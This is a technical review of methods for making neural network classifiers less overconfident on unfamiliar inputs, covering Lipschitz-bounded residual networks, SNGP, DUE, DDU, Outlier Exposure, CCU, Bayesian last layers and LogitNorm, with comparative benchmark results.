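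The method has also been hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes failed attempts to train DUQ to a reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network. The paper attributes the failures to the gradient penalty and reports that DUQ did train with spectral normalisation instead and careful tuning. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces the penalty with a feature extractor that is bi-Lipschitz by construction.

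### How residual blocks preserve distance

Most later methods rely on residual networks, in which each block computes a correction g(x) and adds it to its input, giving x + g(x). Suppose that g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, with α below 1. For two inputs x and x′, the difference between the block's outputs is

(x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

The second bracket has length at most α‖x − x′‖. The sum is longest when the two brackets point the same way, so its length is at most (1 + α)‖x − x′‖. It is shortest when they point in opposite directions, but because α < 1, the second bracket can cancel only part of x − x′, and the sum's length is at least (1 − α)‖x − x′‖.

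The outputs of one block are the inputs of the next, so the same argument applies again. After n blocks,

(1 − α)ⁿ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ⁿ · ‖x − x′‖

Spectral normalisation gives both bounds here. If each correction consists of one linear layer and an activation such as ReLU, keeping the layer's largest singular value at or below a coefficient under 1 also keeps α under 1. An upper bound on the corrections therefore gives a lower bound on the whole map, which would not be true in a network without the added input.

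The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For twelve blocks and α = 0.1, distances stay between 0.28 and 3.1 times their original size. For α = 0.5, the limits are 0.0002 and 130 times. Liu and colleagues state the result for α up to and including 1, but at α = 1 the lower limit is 0, and a block with g(x) = −x maps every input to zero.

The result also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input, a condition that Liu and colleagues added in 2022. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, while a common residual network for CIFAR has 640 features, so the network cannot preserve distances in every direction. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict preservation is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, since a very tight limit on the corrections would leave the network close to the identity map and unable to learn much. They tune the coefficient and aim to preserve distances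 approximately.

Spectral normalisation controls Euclidean distance, which for images means differences between pixel values. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together lead the features to preserve a more meaningful distance, because the upper bound makes them less sensitive to pixel noise and the lower bound keeps them sensitive to real differences. The proof doesn't establish this, because it treats pixel changes of the same size alike, whether or not they alter what the picture shows.

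### SNGP: from variance to lower confidence

Spectral-normalised Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), the method of Liu and colleagues, combines a spectrally normalised residual network with a Gaussian process as its output layer. An exact Gaussian process would have to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every training image, 50,000 of each for CIFAR-10. SNGP approximates it in four steps:

1. Multiply the features by a fixed random matrix, add fixed random offsets and take cosines, which gives 1,024 new numbers, Φ(x). The dot product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′) approximates the radial kernel.
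2. Compute each logit as a weighted sum of these numbers, and learn the weights together with the rest of the network.
3. In the last pass through the training data, compute a covariance matrix Σ that records how precisely the data determine the weights.
4. For a new input, compute the variance Φ(x)ᵀ Σ Φ(x) as well as the logits.

The variance is small if Φ(x) points in directions that many training images share, and large if it points in directions that few of them cover. The 2022 version then divides the logits by a number that depends on the variance:

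probabilities = softmax(logits / √(1 + (π/8) · variance))

This works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input. The predicted class stays the same, but the margins shrink. For logits of 6, 3 and 0:

| Variance | Divisor | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.50 |

How much this lowers confidence depends on the scale of the variance. In the 2020 version, the kernel has an amplitude of 1, so the variance cannot rise much above 1. By this formula, that would lower a confidence of 0.95 only to about 0.92. The 2022 version sets the amplitude using held-out images from the training distribution.

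Far from the data, the logits themselves matter more. In a Gaussian process, each logit is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images, and all of those similarities approach 0 as the features move away. Logits of 6, 3 and 0 would all approach 0, and confidence would fall toward one third, the minimum for three classes. Random cosines reproduce this only approximately, because a cosine keeps oscillating instead of decaying to 0.

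Here the Lipschitz bounds are meant to make distance between features a usable guide to distance between inputs, rather than to limit the logits as they do in the previous section's ceiling on confidence. The output layer lowers confidence.

### DUE and DDU

A layer with a fixed number of cosines has a fixed number of weights, and enough training data will determine all of them precisely. The variance then falls everywhere, including where there are no data. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows this on a one-dimensional problem. In regions without data, SNGP's uncertainty was wide after training on 1,000 points, but after training on a million it was about as narrow as it was among the training points.

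Their alternative, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), keeps the spectrally normalised residual network but uses an inducing-point Gaussian process, which replaces the training set with a few artificial points in feature space whose positions are learned. Ten points are enough for CIFAR-10, and the network runs only 3% slower than an ordinary one. Unlike SNGP, DUE also constrains the batch normalisation layers, which rescale features during training. The version trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 0.958 in distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images.

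Van Amersfoort and colleagues also explain why a Gaussian process on top of an unconstrained network can make collapse worse. Its training objective includes a complexity penalty that contains the log determinant of a matrix of similarities between training features. The determinant approaches 0 as the features line up or bunch together, so squeezing them reduces the penalty. In a two-class problem in the plane, an unconstrained network flattened the whole plane onto a line, and a point that had been far from both classes landed on top of the training data.

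Liu and colleagues replied in 2022 with their own toy problem. In it, the inducing-point process did not return to a score of 0 away from the data, while the random cosines stayed close to an exact Gaussian process apart from some ripples. They added that newer versions of the inducing-point method may not have this fault. Each group's approximation did better in that group's own example, and neither example shows which fault matters more for images.

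In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) ask whether special output layers are necessary. Their method, DDU, trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary softmax layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class's training images, with its own mean and covariance. DDU treats an input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under the mixture of these Gaussians.

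DDU separates two kinds of uncertainty. A badly written digit may be ambiguous between a 3 and an 8, and no amount of training data would settle which it is. A photograph of a shoe is unfamiliar to a digit classifier because its training data contained no shoes. DDU measures ambiguity by the spread of the softmax probabilities and unfamiliarity by the feature density. Mukhoti and colleagues object that DUQ confuses the two, since an ambiguous digit lies between two centroids and has low K values for both.

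Fitting a density after training does not change the softmax probabilities, so DDU can flag an input as unfamiliar and still assign a probability of 0.99 to the wrong class. Its users therefore have to check the density before trusting the confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues defend separating the two measures, arguing that softmax uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs is inconsistent and may be high for one trained network and low for another trained on the same data.

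### Results on images and on requests to a chatbot

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with an ordinary network and with a deep ensemble that averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks. All used the same 28-layer residual architecture, and the figures are averages over ten runs. The 2020 paper reports AUPR and the 2022 paper reports AUROC.

| Training data and OOD data | AUPR (2020): ordinary / SNGP / ensemble | AUROC (2022): ordinary / SNGP / ensemble |
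|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.781 / 0.990 / 0.964 | 0.946 / 0.960 / 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.835 / 0.905 / 0.888 | 0.893 / 0.902 / 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.882 / 0.923 / 0.888 | 0.799 / 0.846 / 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.745 / 0.801 / 0.780 | 0.795 / 0.798 / 0.814 |

In 2020 SNGP came first on every pair. In 2022 it still led on house numbers (SVHN), but the ensemble did better on both near-OOD pairs, and SNGP beat the ordinary network by only 0.003 when trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. Part of the change comes from the score. The 2020 experiments used the Dempster-Shafer metric, which depends on the size of the logits, whereas the 2022 table uses confidence. According to the later paper, the Dempster-Shafer metric gives an AUROC of 0.984 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Changing the score can therefore make more difference than replacing an ordinary network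 with SNGP, which raises the AUROC by 0.014 on that pair. SNGP's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the ordinary network's in 2022, and in the 2020 tests on CIFAR-10 it took about 6 milliseconds per image, compared with 38 for the ensemble.

These figures concern ranking. For the level of confidence, the most relevant results in the 2022 paper come from blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted test images. On corrupted CIFAR-100, ECE was 25.8% for the ordinary network, 14.6% for the ensemble and 6.0% for SNGP. The improvement is large, but the comparison isn't quite even, because choosing the kernel amplitude on held-out data rescales SNGP's logits in much the same way as temperature scaling, as Liu and colleagues note. Mukhoti and colleagues measured ECE after temperature scaling and reported 0.85% for the ordinary network and 1.8% for SNGP on clean CIFAR-10 images. They did not repeat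 the comparison on corrupted images.

Their tests of OOD detection, averaged over 25 runs of the same 28-layer architecture, were also less favourable to SNGP. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 had these AUROCs:

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
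| Ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DUQ was worse than the ordinary network on all three datasets. SNGP was better on the two collections of objects but not on the house numbers, where its designers had found a gain. When both were trained on CIFAR-100, SNGP was worse than the ordinary network at detecting Tiny ImageNet (0.789 against 0.815). DDU did about as well as the ensemble. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to be hard for ImageNet classifiers, DDU again scored highest, but only 0.594 with one standard architecture and 0.632 with a wider one, not far above guessing. Gillis and Trappenberg repeat a warning from earlier work that the reliability of these single-network methods is sensitive to architecture and training choices, which is consistent with the conflicting results for SNGP.

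In the original experiments, SNGP beat an ordinary network most clearly on language. A chatbot has to recognise which of its services a user wants and should decline requests that fit none of them. Liu and colleagues used a dataset with 150 kinds of request and 1,500 sentences that fit none of them. They trained BERT, a transformer for text, only on sentences that fit one of the 150 kinds.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | AUPR | ECE |
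|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5 | 0.897 | 0.757 | 0.024 |
| SNGP | 96.6 | 0.969 | 0.880 | 0.014 |
| Ensemble of ten | 97.5 | 0.964 | 0.862 | 0.013 |

SNGP matched the ensemble with a fraction of the compute. However, the residual result probably does not explain this success, because BERT uses dot-product attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant. Its attention blocks therefore cannot satisfy the condition that α is below 1 for all inputs.

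### Two applications from 2026

Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, tested SNGP on microscope images. They trained an 18-layer residual network on white blood cells from the Acevedo collection and used six other collections as OOD data. The ordinary network's AUROC ranged from 0.386 to 0.957. The lowest value was for heart tissue and is below 0.5, which means the network was usually more confident about heart tissue than about the blood cells it was trained to classify. SNGP's AUROC ranged from 0.971 to 1.000. Its accuracy on blood cells was 98.1%, compared with 98.4% for the ordinary network.

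Meleti and Nirschl ranked inputs by confidence and also plotted the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes. SNGP's entropy was higher on OOD images than the ordinary network's, which is more direct evidence of reduced confidence than most of the CIFAR experiments provide. They did not compare SNGP with a deep ensemble, and many of their OOD images show a different organ.

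Results were more mixed with a second training set, Wong, which contains images of protein deposits in brain tissue. SNGP scored between 0.845 and 0.961 on five other collections, while the ordinary network scored between 0.497 and 0.857. On the sixth, Tang, SNGP scored 0.448, slightly below the ordinary network's 0.464 and worse than guessing. Tang also shows brain deposits and uses the same class labels, and by a standard measure of difference between image collections it is far closer to Wong than the other five are. High confidence on Tang could therefore be justified. Meleti and Nirschl do not report accuracy on Tang, so their results don't show whether SNGP was overconfident there.

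Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, apply the idea to a vision transformer pretrained on other images. They replace its output layer with two Bayesian layers, whose weights are probability distributions rather than fixed numbers. Spectral normalisation divides the mean and the spread of each layer's weights by the same estimated singular value, which keeps the layer's Lipschitz constant near 1. They draw 50 sets of weights for each image and use the variation in the predicted class's probability as the measure of uncertainty.

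They describe the resulting network as bi-Lipschitz, but they enforce only the upper bound, and only on the two new layers. For the lower bound, they assume that pretraining has kept the transformer's features from collapsing, and they say the hidden layer in between helps, but they measure neither. The new layers can't supply a lower bound by themselves, because ReLU turns all negative values into zero and the last layer reduces several hundred features to between four and eight logits.

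Schäfer and colleagues tested their network with wrong training labels, corrupted images and deliberately perturbed images, but not with images from outside the known classes. On corrupted images, its accuracy and confidence differed negligibly from those of the same Bayesian layers without spectral normalisation. The main benefit of normalisation was more consistent uncertainty estimates across training runs and datasets.

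## The view that low confidence must be built in or trained for directly

Upper and lower Lipschitz bounds restrict how a network responds to differences between inputs, but neither requires the network to be uncertain anywhere. Other researchers therefore target confidence directly, either by training the network to give every class equal probability on unfamiliar inputs or by changing how it computes probabilities. Much of the theoretical case for this approach depends on a theorem about ReLU networks.

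### Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

Hein and colleagues prove that an ordinary ReLU network becomes practically certain of one class as its input moves away from the origin in almost any straight direction. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so while the same units stay positive, the network computes a linear formula, Vx + a, with one row of V and one entry of a for each class. Because a network has finitely many units, there are finitely many patterns of positive and negative units, and these divide the input space into finitely many convex regions, each with its own V and a.

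Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves the point αx outwards along a ray. The point cannot leave a region and return, because each region is convex and so contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Since there are finitely many regions, the point must eventually stay in one of them.

In that last region the logit of class k is α·(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the row of V for that class. Each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit. Suppose the three logits are 0.02α + 1, 0.01α + 4 and −0.01α. The first two are equal at α = 300, where confidence is 0.5. Confidence rises to 0.88 at α = 500 and 0.999 at α = 1,000.

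The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical, because the margin between two classes with identical rows would stay constant. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine identical rows in a normally trained network, but someone could construct them. For example, ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) forms a tent between −1 and 1 and is 0 elsewhere, so a network whose logits are all multiples of it gives equal probabilities outside that interval. Hein and colleagues leave open how training could enforce such behaviour. The theorem holds for almost every direction, but can fail along exceptional rays where two classes tie for the highest rate. It also does not cover transformers, because attention is not piecewise linear.

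Every network covered by the theorem has a finite Lipschitz constant L, equal to the largest singular value of V across its regions. A finite L therefore does not prevent overconfidence by itself, and reducing L only delays the rise in confidence. If the three logits above were 100 times smaller, L would be 100 times smaller too, and the network would reach a confidence of 0.999 at α = 70,300 instead of 1,000. Temperature scaling likewise only delays the rise in confidence.

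Hein and colleagues contrast this with a radial basis function network. Its logits, like those of a Gaussian process, are weighted sums of similarities to the training inputs x_l. The similarity here is exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), which approaches zero far from the data, so each probability approaches 1/K. For example, if there are ten classes, γ = 1, and the absolute differences between any two classes' weights add up to at most 100, then every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once x is at least 2.64 from the nearest training input. This network also has a finite L, but its logits behave differently far from the data, and L does not determine that behavior.

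### Ensembles and other uncertainty scores

A better uncertainty score, or several networks instead of one, might seem to offer a way out. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, study what happens to such scores when a single feature of the input grows, such as one laboratory value in a patient's record. They prove that four common scores settle at fixed values:

- the confidence
- the entropy of the predicted probabilities
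- the variance of the predictions across several networks
- the mutual information, which is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions

The result covers ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated predictions with randomly chosen units switched off. It requires every network's V to have no zero entries in the region where the input ends up.

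For a single network, Ulmer and Cinà also show that confidence tends to 1 if the logits grow at different rates with the chosen feature. For an ensemble, the fixed value can be well below 1. If three of five networks approach full confidence in one class and the other two in another, the average confidence settles at 0.6, and a user could still treat the disagreement as a warning.

Ulmer and Cinà's experiments with two interlocking crescents of points fit this reading. A single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble all produced large regions of constant uncertainty extending away from the data. These regions were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ. The theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps rising with distance, but it does not establish that every ensemble is overconfident far from the data. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the theorem extends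 to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers.

### Training on noise

The most direct remedy is to show the network unfamiliar inputs during training and penalise its confidence on them. Hein and colleagues add the logarithm of the network's confidence on noise images to the usual loss. This term is lowest when each of the K classes has probability 1/K. Half of each training batch is noise. They make it by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the images and stretching their contrast.

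This method is called confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), searches near each noise image for the perturbation that raises confidence most and penalises confidence on the perturbed image, so that confidence stays low there too. The table gives average confidence on OOD images.

| Trained on | OOD images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
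|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.570 | 0.290 | 0.234 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.560 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.551 | 0.435 |
| SVHN | classrooms | 0.722 | 0.364 | 0.148 |

Training the CIFAR-10 network on noise cut its confidence on images of house numbers, which were not in its training data, from 0.800 to 0.263. Its confidence on CIFAR-10 test images barely changed, from 0.949 to 0.948, and its error rate fell slightly, from 8.87% to 8.44%. A small Lipschitz constant, by contrast, also lowers confidence on in-distribution images.

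But the same training did not reduce the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 or on photographs of classrooms, where confidence rose from 0.738 to 0.745. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the OOD images are structured like the training images.

### Training on real outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich use real data instead of noise in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). Their method has the same form, a normal training loss plus a weighted loss on outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that, for classifiers, the outlier loss encourages equal probabilities for all classes. The survey adds that the method requires collecting outliers. Nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar input in advance, so the method depends on the network's low confidence carrying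 over to outliers from other sources, and Hendrycks and his co-authors report that it does.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, tested this independently. Their outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large, varied collection of small pictures. They also trained two versions of ACET, one starting its searches from these pictures and the other from random noise. The table gives the AUROC of each network's confidence.

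| Training data, OOD data | Ordinary | ACET, noise | ACET, pictures | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.958 | 0.828 | 0.937 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.853 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.788 | 0.846 | 0.739 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.786 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.816 |

Outlier Exposure beat ordinary training on all four pairs, including the near-OOD pairs on which training with noise had made no difference. The gain on house numbers is good evidence that the training carries over to outliers unlike those it used, because photographs of house numbers look quite different from a general collection of pictures. The CIFAR-10 network's near-OOD result, 0.953, is less surprising because the training outliers and the CIFAR-100 test images both came from 80 Million Tiny Images.

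Critics object that the outcome depends on which outliers the trainer chooses, and the two ACET columns support this objection. Training on pictures gave the CIFAR-10 network a better AUROC on house numbers than training on noise, but it gave the CIFAR-100 network a worse one. Both versions of ACET did worse than ordinary training on three of the four pairs. In the original experiments by Hein and colleagues, ACET had raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981. The ordinary network in the later comparison already scored 0.958, so there was much less room to improve.

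One reply is to train on outliers that are as varied as possible, and the results for Outlier Exposure support this. However, those results measure how well confidence ranks in-distribution inputs above OOD inputs. Meinke and Hein do not give the average confidence of networks trained with Outlier Exposure on the OOD datasets.

### CCU: a guarantee from density models

However good the outliers are, a ReLU network trained on them is still a ReLU network, and the theorem still applies to it. Meinke and Hein therefore change how the network computes its probabilities. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), uses the mixture that Liu and colleagues derived, which gives weight q to the classifier's own prediction and 1 − q to equal probabilities. SNGP approaches this mixture through its output layer, whereas CCU calculates q explicitly from two density models, one for familiar inputs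 and one for outliers:

q = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ·p_out(x))

Here p_in and p_out are the two densities at x, and λ is how common outliers are relative to familiar inputs. Meinke and Hein set λ to 1.

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians fitted to the pixel values, using a distance adapted to how the training images vary. The Gaussians for outliers must be wider than those for familiar inputs, and Meinke and Hein keep them at least twice as wide during training. Far from the data, both densities shrink towards 0, but the density for familiar inputs shrinks much faster because its Gaussians are narrower, so q tends to 0.

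Suppose the densities p_in and p_out are Gaussian bumps with the same centre and height, and with widths σ and 2σ respectively. At distance r, the ratio of p_in to p_out is exp(−3r²/(8σ²)). If the classifier is completely certain of one of ten classes, CCU's confidence is 0.55 at the centre, 0.26 at 2σ and 0.102 at 4σ, where the classifier's certainty has almost no effect. For any ε above 0, Meinke and Hein calculate a distance beyond which they prove that no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/K.

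On natural images, CCU did about as well as Outlier Exposure. For the CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC was 0.982 on SVHN and 0.942 on CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-100 network, it was 0.942 on SVHN and 0.802 on CIFAR-10. CCU had the highest AUROC on only one of the four pairs, so the main benefit of the density models is the guarantee rather than better detection.

In Meinke and Hein's results table, CCU raised the test error rate from 23.3% to 25.9% on the harder CIFAR-100 and from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10, although they write that it loses no test accuracy. CCU also gave 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 0.11, almost the minimum, even though all of them belong to known classes.

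### A Bayesian last layer

A cheaper change leaves the trained network alone and treats the weights of its last layer as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace these weights with a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and average the predictions over it. For two classes and features φ, this approximately amounts to SNGP's correction, which divides the score μᵀφ by √(1 + (π/8) · φᵀΣφ). Here, however, the features come straight from a ReLU network, without SNGP's cosines, and grow without limit along a ray. Multiplying φ by 10 multiplies μᵀφ by 10 and the variance φᵀΣφ by 100, so for large features the square root also grows about tenfold. The two effects cancel and the corrected score levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence far away tends to a limit no higher than

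1 / (1 + exp(−‖μ‖ / √((π/8) · λ_min)))

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. With ‖μ‖ = 1, the bound is 0.69 for λ_min = 4 and 0.83 for λ_min = 1, but for λ_min = 0.01 it exceeds 0.999999. The limit is always below 1, but it need not be anywhere near the ideal of ½. A large training set can determine the weights precisely in some direction, which makes λ_min small and the guarantee nearly empty.

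They obtain Σ from a Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the training loss (including a penalty on large weights) curves around the trained weights. The approximation needs no retraining and, with the formula above, doesn't move the boundary between the classes. Its main setting is the prior variance, which describes how widely the weights could vary before any data arrive. Raising the variance lowers confidence both far from the training data and near it, so a high setting makes the network underconfident on ordinary inputs.

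Kristiadi and colleagues compared the original network, temperature scaling and the Bayesian version on a two-class toy problem. All three can look reasonable close to the data, but only the Bayesian version remained uncertain far from it. Their proof covers only two classes, and they rely on experiments for problems with more classes.

### Normalising the logits

Wei and colleagues traced overconfidence to the growth of the logits during training, and their loss, LogitNorm, removes the incentive for that growth. It divides the logits by τ‖f‖ before softmax, where ‖f‖ is the length of the logit vector and τ is a constant. Doubling all the logits then has no effect on the loss, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing the vector's direction.

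The division gives every logit vector the length 1/τ. With ten classes, this caps confidence at 0.24 for τ = 1 and at 0.9998 for τ = 0.1, at any distance from the data. Along a ray, the direction of the logit vector normally converges, so confidence approaches a fixed value, but that value need not be close to 1/K. The cap holds only if the user normalises the logits when making predictions. With the raw logits, the ReLU theorem still applies.

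Normalisation also does not limit sensitivity to the input. Suppose two inputs have logits (0.01, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.01), which are 0.028 apart. Dividing each logit vector by its length puts them 2 apart, the greatest distance possible between vectors of length 1. LogitNorm therefore controls the size of the logits without imposing a Lipschitz bound.

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that LogitNorm squeezes the features of training images into a few directions. Ding, Liu and colleagues also argue that it encourages features to bunch near the origin, where those of OOD images already tend to lie. Their extension, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class and every other class, and needs no τ. They tested it on the OpenOOD benchmark,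 using confidence as the score. Each cell gives the AUROC for ordinary training, LogitNorm and ELogitNorm, in that order.

| Training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 / 0.923 / 0.929 | 0.907 / 0.967 / 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 / 0.785 / 0.797 | 0.778 / 0.815 / 0.845 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 / 0.827 / 0.831 | 0.901 / 0.930 / 0.936 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.760 / 0.746 / 0.769 | 0.852 / 0.915 / 0.932 |

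Both methods improved far-OOD detection on every dataset. On near-OOD images, LogitNorm helped only the CIFAR-10 network, and ELogitNorm was slightly worse than ordinary training on two of the four datasets. Accuracy fell only slightly. After 100 passes through CIFAR-10, it was 95.1% with ordinary training, 94.3% with LogitNorm and 94.5% with ELogitNorm.

Calibration depends heavily on how the user scales the logits at prediction time. On CIFAR-10, ELogitNorm had an ECE of 1.8% with its own scaling, compared with 3.3% for an ordinary network with raw logits. With raw logits, ELogitNorm's ECE was 26.7% and LogitNorm's was 58.7%. Since LogitNorm's accuracy is about 94%, an error that large has to come mostly from underconfidence. Ding and colleagues claim that ELogitNorm has the lowest ECE under every scaling, but these figures support that only when ELogitNorm uses its own scaling.

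With two classes, ELogitNorm gives every input the same confidence, familiar or not, because it divides the margin by the distance from the decision boundary, and the margin is proportional to that distance. Confidence can vary when there are more classes, but Ding and colleagues do not report its average on OOD images.

### Distance and the range of pixel values

Images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data because their pixel values are bounded. With values between 0 and 1, any two CIFAR images are at most about 55 apart in Euclidean distance. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to a bounded range, and they tested whether the same construction still produces overconfident predictions there.

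They multiplied random noise images by the smallest factor that brought the network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 8.1, which puts many pixel values outside the permitted range. After they clipped the values to that range, the network still gave 99.9% of the images a confidence above 95%. ACET reduced this share to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for the network trained on house numbers.

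Overconfidence therefore also occurs within the pixel range, though not here on natural photographs. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping the values at 1 sets nearly nine-tenths of them to 1, which leaves a mostly white image with scattered specks. The theorem gives no estimate of the network's confidence on a photograph of an unknown object.

CCU's guarantee is similarly limited because it applies only beyond a certain distance from the training images, and an unfamiliar photograph may well be closer than that. For such photographs, CCU relies on what it learned from outliers, as Outlier Exposure does.

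Meinke and Hein reply that noise should be trivial to recognise, so a detector that fails on it has a serious defect. The theorem also matters more for data without a fixed range, such as the medical records that Ulmer and Cinà consider. They analyse the kind of shift that occurs when a misplaced decimal point in a laboratory value multiplies one feature by ten and leaves the rest unchanged.

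## What a Lipschitz bound permits on inputs near and far from the training data

A Lipschitz bound limits how quickly a network's confidence can rise or fall as the input changes. Confidence therefore stays low near an input on which the network is undecided, and stays high near a training image on which it is almost certain, even if the nearby input shows something absent from the training data.

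### Close to a training image

Suppose a network has L = 1 and a confidence of 0.99 on some training image. Confidence equals 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(−m_j) over the rival classes, so S is 1/99 at this image. Moving the input by a distance d shrinks each margin by at most √2·d, which multiplies each term of S by at most exp(√2·d). The probability of the same class is therefore still at least

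1 / (1 + exp(√2·d)/99)

This floor is 0.96 at d = 1, 0.85 at d = 2, and 0.5 at d = 3.25. An OOD image at a distance of 2 from the training image must therefore receive a confidence of at least 0.85. Lowering that minimum requires raising L or making the network less certain about the training image.

For other constants, L·d takes the place of d, so a smaller L widens the region in which confidence must stay high. With L = 0.05, the floor on confidence is at least 0.66 for every valid CIFAR image, because no two are more than about 55 apart. A network with that constant and a confidence of 0.99 on one photograph would therefore have to predict the same class for every possible image.

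The calculation holds whether or not the first prediction is right. If a network with L = 1 labels an image of a house number "truck" with 0.99 confidence, it must also predict "truck" for every image within a distance of 3.25 from that image. Brau and colleagues give the same warning about robustness certificates and add that certifying correctness would require the true label at prediction time, which no current method can supply.

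### Far from the training data

The ceiling on confidence applies to distance from an input with equal logits, and it stops being useful a short distance from that input. The table gives both limits for ten classes and L = 1, using the lowest valid ceiling. The distance for each limit is measured from a different input.

| Distance | Floor, from an input with confidence 0.99 | Ceiling, from an input with equal logits |
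|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.10 (no limit) | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.10 (no limit) | 0.9998 |

The ceiling passes 0.99 at a distance of 6.4, and the simpler version with √2 exceeds 0.9999 at 10. Most of the range of CIFAR images lies beyond those distances. With L = 34.7, the constant LiST selected for CIFAR-10, the floor falls to 0.5 at a distance of 0.09. With this constant, a network's output on one photograph puts almost no limit on its output for a different one.

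A linear classifier shows how a small constant can coexist with near-certainty. Suppose it separates polar bears from black bears by average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the score

score = 13.86 × (average brightness − 0.5)

For CIFAR-sized images, this score has a Lipschitz constant of 0.25. If the polar bear photographs have an average brightness of 0.6, their score is 1.39 and their confidence is 0.80. A blank white image has a score of 6.93, so the classifier labels it "polar bear" with a confidence of 0.999. If pixel values had no upper limit, confidence would tend to 1 as brightness increased, as it does for ReLU networks along almost every direction in input space.

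Other functions with the same constant behave differently. In the earlier example with training inputs at −1 and 1, three different scores all have L = 1. The first is the input itself. The second, from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), is half the difference between the distances to the two classes. The third, from *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018), peaks at each training input and falls to zero at a distance of 1. The second and third were designed to resist perturbations, not to handle OOD inputs.

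| Input | Confidence, linear score | Confidence, Yang and colleagues | Confidence, Huster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

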